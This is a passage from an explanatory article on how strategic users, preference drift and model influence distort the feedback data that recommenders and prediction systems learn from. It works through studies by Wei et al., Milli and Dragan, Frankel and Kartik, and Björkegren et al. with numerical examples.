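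Inconsistency and influence from predictions need different tests. Asking people the same question twice can reveal inconsistency, but it won't reveal influence if they see the same prediction both times. Influence can even make people look more reliable, because it moves all their answers towards the same number.

Developers can't use either problem to identify non-strategic users. A strategic user who changes tactics will also look inconsistent, and a non-strategic user may have firm opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological characteristics predicted almost none of the variation in inconsistency, so developers can't easily screen for inconsistent users in advance.

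### When preferences change along with the model

Hardt's basic model assumes that people's underlying preferences stay the same. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption for models that learn from their own outputs. In each round, the model produces several candidates and users choose the one they like best. Developers train the next model on the chosen outputs, and users' preferences move slightly towards what the new model typically produces.

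If developers train only on these choices, the model can end up producing a single kind of output and users preferring that kind, even though everyone always chooses sincerely. Wei and colleagues prove that this will happen for any kind of output that has distinct features and starts with a large enough advantage in both the model's output and users' preferences.

Even fixed preferences can have this effect. Suppose that a chatbot writes half its answers in style A and half in style B, and that users who see one of each choose A 60% of the time. If users always choose between two random answers, A's share of the chosen answers is 55% after one round of training, 89% after ten and 99% after twenty. Style B nearly disappears, although users would still choose it over A 40% of the time. If half of each round's training data instead came from a fixed collection split equally between the two styles,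 A's share would settle at about 55%.

Wei and colleagues saw the same pattern in experiments with real image models and simulated users. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplane images rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cat images came to dominate instead. But when 90% of each round's training data came from a balanced collection of real images, the mix stayed close to even whichever the users initially preferred. A small language model trained on news stories came to write mostly about sport or mostly about science, depending on the users' initial preference.

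These experiments are better evidence about repeated selection than about influence. The simulated users' preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, so they had changed little by the end. Making preferences change faster slowed the takeover at first, because users came to like the variety the model was still producing.

The researchers also prove that enough outside data leads to a single outcome from any starting point, but their condition is extremely strict. With the settings in the main experiments, users' choices would have to make up less than one part in ten billion of the training data. In practice the image models were stable with 10%, so the proven limit is far below the amount of this feedback a system can safely use.

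A lasting change in preferences would also make Hardt's method of recovering the signal less useful. If people watch a video more only because the platform promotes it, they will stop when the promotion stops. But once promotion has changed people's tastes, a test with random predictions will measure the new tastes, not the original ones.

Wei and colleagues outline, but don't analyse, an extension in which several groups of users share one model and change their preferences at different rates. In such a system, strategic users' choices would help determine what everyone sees, so they could also affect non-strategic users' later preferences.

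## How to read feedback when the user's type is unknown

A platform that knew which users were strategic could correct each group's feedback separately. Usually, though, a platform sees only that someone heard a song and didn't press "like". They may have disliked the song, enjoyed it but not bothered to respond, or enjoyed it but held back the "like" because they didn't want more of the same.

### What a missing like means

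Suppose a listener enjoys half of the songs a service plays. A naive listener clicks "like" on 90% of the songs they enjoy and 10% of the others. A strategic listener also clicks "like" on 10% of the songs they don't enjoy, but on only 45% of those they do, because they hold back likes that would fill their feed with similar songs.

If the service assumes that everyone is naive, Bayes' rule puts the probability that a user enjoyed a song they didn't give a like at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9), or 0.10. If it knows that 40% of users are strategic, the chance that an enjoyed song gets no like is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.28. The probability that the user enjoyed the song is then 0.28/(0.28 + 0.9), or about 0.24.

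A like is much less ambiguous, since neither kind of user gives many likes to songs they don't enjoy. The probability that a user enjoyed a song they liked is 0.90 if everyone is naive and 0.88 with the mixture. In this example, the service should therefore treat silence as weaker evidence but can interpret likes almost as if everyone were naive. It would have to discount likes too if many users pressed like on songs they hated, as the Blink-182 fan did.

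A service can't always tell which type a user is by collecting more of their likes. A strategic user who enjoys half the songs and a naive user who enjoys about 22% of them both like 27.5%, so the number of likes alone will never distinguish them. The service needs some other evidence of what a user enjoys, such as a private survey. If the survey showed that someone enjoyed ten particular songs, and they had liked only five of them, the probability that they were strategic would rise from 40% to about 99%.

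### Literal and pedagogic people

Without such evidence, a developer has to choose an assumption that might be wrong. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares two such mistakes for a robot that learns a person's goal by watching them. A *literal* human simply pursues the goal, and a literal robot assumes that the human is doing this. A *pedagogic* human chooses actions that will teach the goal to a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes that the human is teaching in this way.

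In their example, the robot has to learn whether people may walk on the grass. If they may, a literal person chooses the grass and the pavement equally often, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to make the point. If they may not, both take the pavement. Suppose that the two possibilities start out equally likely and the robot sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot puts the chance that grass is allowed at one third, and a pedagogic robot puts it at zero. The average squared errors in these probabilities are:

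| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 0.167 | 0.056 |
| Pedagogic robot | 0.250 | 0 |

The pedagogic robot makes the largest errors when it watches a literal person, because it treats a casual choice of route as a deliberate message.

Milli and Dragan prove that the same ranking holds in every *common-payoff game*, meaning a game in which the human and the robot always receive the same payoff. If U(human, robot) is that payoff, then

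U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic).

The proof takes one step for each inequality. The pedagogic robot is the best partner for a pedagogic human, so replacing it with a literal robot can't help. A pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human would, since the purpose of teaching the robot is to get a better result. The literal robot is the best partner for a literal human, so replacing it with a pedagogic robot can't help either. The proof doesn't require the human to be perfectly rational, as long as trying to teach doesn't make things worse.

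So if a robot is going to be wrong about people, taking teachers literally is a safer mistake than looking for lessons where there are none. But in the grass example, the pedagogic robot still has the lower average error if more than 60% of people are pedagogic.

### What happened with real teachers

Milli and Dragan tested this on data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people moved across a grid of coloured tiles to a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, and the robot had to infer from a person's path which colours were safe. Some participants earned points only for their own path. Others knew that a learner would see their path before playing on a different grid, and that they would also earn the learner's points. These participants tended to visit more of the safe colours and sometimes looped on safe tiles.

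As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with pedagogic ones. The literal robot also did slightly, but not significantly, better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach. In simulations where teachers behaved exactly as the pedagogic model predicts, however, the pedagogic robot did better.

One reason is that people who try to teach don't all do it in the same way, or all the time. The pedagogic model described only 70% of the participants in the teaching group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which the other 30% behaved literally, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so real teachers must also have departed from the model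 in ways the researchers hadn't identified.

A mixture of the two models of people predicted the teachers' moves far better than either model alone, but it didn't improve the pedagogic robot's guesses about the tiles. Milli and Dragan prove that a model with better predictions of behaviour can be worse for inferring the goals behind it.

Their counterexample also works with songs. Suppose a listener enjoys six songs out of nine, presses "like" on four of those and doesn't react to the other two. Of the three songs they don't enjoy, they skip two and don't react to one. In model 1, the listener likes two thirds of the songs they enjoy, which is correct. In model 2, they like only one third. Model 1 makes the observed reactions four times as likely as model 2 does. But if the service starts from a 50% chance that the listener enjoys a song, model 1 still gives 50% after no reaction, while model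 2 gives two thirds, which is the true share. Model 2 does better only because its mistake offsets the mistaken starting point. If the service had started from two thirds, model 1 would have given the right answer. A developer who corrects one wrong assumption about users can therefore make the inferences worse until they correct the others.

### When user and system want different things

The theorem requires a shared payoff, which loan applicants and lenders don't have. Users of a recommender are closer to sharing the platform's goal, but it matters which goal we mean. For the songs, the average squared errors in the estimated probability of enjoyment are:

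| | Naive user | Strategic user |
|---|---|---|
| Service assumes naive | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Service assumes strategic | 0.13 | 0.21 |

Here the worse mistake is to take strategic users literally. This gives an error of 0.27, which is larger than the 0.25 the service would get by ignoring likes and always guessing 50%. The middle step of the proof fails because strategic users use their likes to get better songs later, not to report whether they enjoyed this one.

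If the payoff is the quality of later recommendations, the theorem may still apply. The horror fan who ignored two comedies got a better feed from a service that took the clicks literally, even though its record of their tastes was wrong.

### How higher stakes muddle the data

Even when everyone's goal is obvious, people differ in how well they can pursue it. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) describes each person by two characteristics. The *natural action* is what the person would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, and *gaming ability* determines how easily they can do more than that. An observer sees only the resulting action, not how much each characteristic contributed to it. As the stakes rise, people's behaviour reveals more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action.

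Suppose pupils' test scores would have a standard deviation of 10 points without coaching. Coaching adds points without teaching the subject, and some pupils gain more from it than others, regardless of the score they would get without it. As the stakes of the test rise, pupils get more coaching and their gains vary more.

| Stakes | Standard deviation of gains from coaching | Share of score differences due to natural scores | Best estimate for a pupil 10 points above average |
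|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 points | 80% | 8 points above |
| Medium | 10 points | 50% | 5 points above |
| High | 20 points | 20% | 2 points above |

When stakes are high, 80% of the differences in scores reflect how much pupils gain from coaching. Coaching makes scores less informative because pupils gain different amounts, not because the gains are large. If every pupil gained exactly 20 points, a school could subtract 20 from each score without losing any information.

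Frankel and Kartik also point out that showing people's actions to more observers can make those actions less informative to the existing observers. For instance, if landlords start checking credit scores, borrowers have more reason to improve their scores artificially, and lenders learn less from the scores.

Something similar may happen with likes, because in the music experiment the prospect of recommendations led frequent users of music services to add more ratings than infrequent users did. If a service makes likes more important, differences in how many likes people give may depend more on their experience with recommenders.

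### Why it can help to use the data less

A designer can reduce the muddle by relying less on the data, as Frankel and Kartik show in a follow-up, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019). Suppose that the designer estimates each person's natural action by multiplying their observed action by a weight b and adding a constant. People game more when b is larger:

observed action = natural action + b × gaming ability.

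If natural actions and gaming ability are unrelated and both have a variance of 1, the weight that best fits data collected under a weight of b is 1/(1 + b²). A designer who starts with data from before anyone gamed will choose a weight of 1. Once people respond, the best fit falls to 0.5. People game less under that lower weight, so the next fit rises to 0.8. The one after falls to 0.61, and retraining eventually settles at about 0.68.

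If the designer also adjusts the constant for the average amount of gaming, the mean squared error is

(1 − b)² + b⁴.

The error is 1.00 at a weight of 1, no better than ignoring the data and giving everyone the same estimate. Retraining settles at a weight of 0.68, where the error is 0.32, but the lowest error is 0.29, at a weight of about 0.59. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 makes slightly worse use of the data, but people game less, and near 0.68 the reduction in gaming matters more.

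The designer has to commit to the lower weight. A developer who retrained on data collected with b at 0.59 would raise the weight to 0.74 and bring the gaming back. The weight of 0.68 is performatively stable, while 0.59 is performatively optimal, at least among rules of this simple form.

The result assumes that the designer cares only about natural actions. If a college also values the ability to prepare for a test, because that ability helps students later, the best weight can be higher than the weight that retraining converges to.

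### Measuring what gaming costs

To choose a weight like this in practice, a designer has to know how strongly people will respond. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured this in the Kenyan field experiment mentioned earlier. Their app recorded how 1,557 smartphone owners used their phones and paid them each week. It resembled the apps that use phone data to decide who gets a small loan. The method had four steps:

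1. In some weeks, pay participants a flat amount and record their natural behaviour.
2. In other weeks, pay them for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call, and record how much it changes.
3. Use the changes to estimate the cost of manipulating each behaviour and how much gaming ability varies between people.
4. Choose the decision rule that should have the smallest error once people respond to it.

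The model assumes that the cost of a change rises with its square, which makes the response proportional to the incentive:

change in behaviour = gaming ability × incentive / cost.

The estimated cost of manipulation was about 0.035 for outgoing texts and 0.48 for outgoing calls. For someone with a gaming ability of 1, a payment of one US cent per text therefore adds about 29 texts a week, while one cent per call adds about 2 calls. Incoming messages and calls were harder to manipulate than outgoing ones. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as someone at the 10th, and much of this variation was unrelated to the characteristics the researchers recorded.

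In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. The researchers compared their "strategy-robust" rules with rules from LASSO, a standard regression method that keeps only a few predictors. The LASSO rule for income added 0.63 cents per outgoing call, subtracted 0.40 cents per outgoing text and added 0.07 cents per incoming text. The robust rule gave calls about the same weight, but subtracted only 0.11 cents per outgoing text and gave incoming texts no separate weight. It also subtracted 0.12 cents for each text sent or received in the evening, which the researchers had found harder to manipulate.

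### How the robust rules performed

Participants' responses were very noisy. When they could see the rule, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, but only 17% were both in that direction and statistically significant. When they knew only what the app was predicting, 61% of the changes were in the wrong direction. For instance, people trying to look like high earners seemed to make fewer calls and send more texts, although these changes weren't significant.

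Across all the characteristics that the app tried to guess, the typical error in the weekly payment, in US dollars, was:

| | LASSO rules | Robust rules |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive to game | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Incentive, but hidden rule | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Incentive and published rule | 4.64 | 4.13 |

The robust rules did slightly worse than the LASSO rules when nobody had a reason to game. When the rules were published, the robust rules had 11% lower error, a statistically significant difference. For income alone, the improvement was 5% and could easily have been chance. Publishing the LASSO rules raised the error by 23%, but switching to robust rules at publication would have raised it by only 9%.

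These gains are modest, partly because phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in participants' income. The model also overestimated gaming. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the published LASSO rules, when the actual error was $4.64, though its prediction of $4.02 for the robust rules was close. When the model left out unexplained differences in people's gaming ability, it predicted the rules' performance no better than assuming that nobody would change their behaviour. We would expect this if most of the damage comes from muddling.

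Once a designer has estimated the costs of manipulation, they can also subtract the predicted manipulation from the behavior they observe, as Björkegren and colleagues explain in a 2026 online appendix. Suppose that someone who earns a cent per text sends 80 in a week. If their gaming ability is 1, they would have sent about 51 without the payment, but if it is 2, they would have sent only about 23. Because the designer doesn't know each user's gaming ability, the correction can be badly wrong for an individual even when it is right on average.

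Experiments like this are expensive, so the researchers also asked 171 people, including some experts, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The costs implied by the guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, rules based on the guesses still achieved about four fifths of the robust method's improvement for income, but made almost no difference for intelligence.

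Doing the same for a recommender would be harder. Every participant in Kenya wanted a larger payment, so the researchers knew which way people would try to push the data. Two listeners who hold back a like from the same song may want different music, and a service would need to know their tastes to work out what they were aiming for. The service could still measure average responses by varying what people believe about the algorithm, as the music experiment did. That would show how many likes are strategic, but not what each strategic user would have liked otherwise.

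### Comparing the two groups' errors

Gaming and influence both add to a user's honest response. To correct for gaming, a developer needs to know what users give up to game the system and what they want from it. To correct for influence, the developer needs to measure how the model's outputs change responses, for example by recovering β from randomly varied predictions. Correcting for influence requires less knowledge of what people want, and the platform already has a record of its predictions.

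The two effects also disappear under different conditions. Suppose everyone would watch a video for 3 minutes if the platform neither promoted it nor learned from their viewing. Promotion adds 2 minutes for non-strategic users and nothing for strategic ones. Strategic users stop a minute earlier if the platform learns from them, because they don't want more videos like it.

| | Platform learns from viewing | Platform doesn't learn from viewing |
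|---|---|---|
| Promotes the video | Non-strategic 5, strategic 2 | Non-strategic 5, strategic 3 |
| Doesn't promote the video | Non-strategic 3, strategic 2 | Non-strategic 3, strategic 3 |

A private mode would correct the strategic users' data but do nothing for the others, who would watch for 5 minutes whether or not anyone was recording. Stopping the promotion would do the opposite. An experiment that randomly varied both could measure both errors in the same population. Users would have to believe that the private mode was private, but a test of promotion works without their knowing about it.

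Which group's data is more useful depends on what the platform is trying to estimate. Suppose it currently promotes the video and learns from viewing, and 70% of users are non-strategic. Average viewing is then 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1 minutes. The non-strategic users' 5 minutes predicts this average better, because it is 0.9 too high, while the strategic users' 2 minutes is 2.1 too low. But if the platform is trying to estimate how long people would watch without its influence, the correct figure is 3 minutes, and the strategic users' 2 minutes is closer.

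An advertiser buying space next to the video needs the first number, and an editor deciding whether the video deserves promotion needs the second. The editor can't assume that strategic users are always the better source, because if they stopped 2.5 minutes early instead of one minute early, the non-strategic users' data would be closer on both questions.

Averaging over many users doesn't remove the error from promotion, but the effects of strategic users with different aims may partly cancel out. For example, some may hold back likes from pop songs while others give them too many. These effects won't cancel out when strategic users all want the same thing, as loan applicants do, or when a whole minority avoids mainstream videos.

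Many people are probably subject to both effects. Suppose someone would watch for 3 minutes out of real interest. If promotion adds a minute and they stop a minute early to protect their feed, the platform still records 3 minutes. This figure matches their real interest by coincidence, and it will stop matching as soon as the platform changes what it promotes or what it learns from.

Users who game the system keep their original preferences, so a developer who can't work out users' aims can try to remove the incentive to game, for example with a private mode or a strategyproof way of combining feedback. If promotion has changed what someone likes, the platform would need feedback from before the promotion, or from similar people who never saw it, to learn what that person originally wanted.
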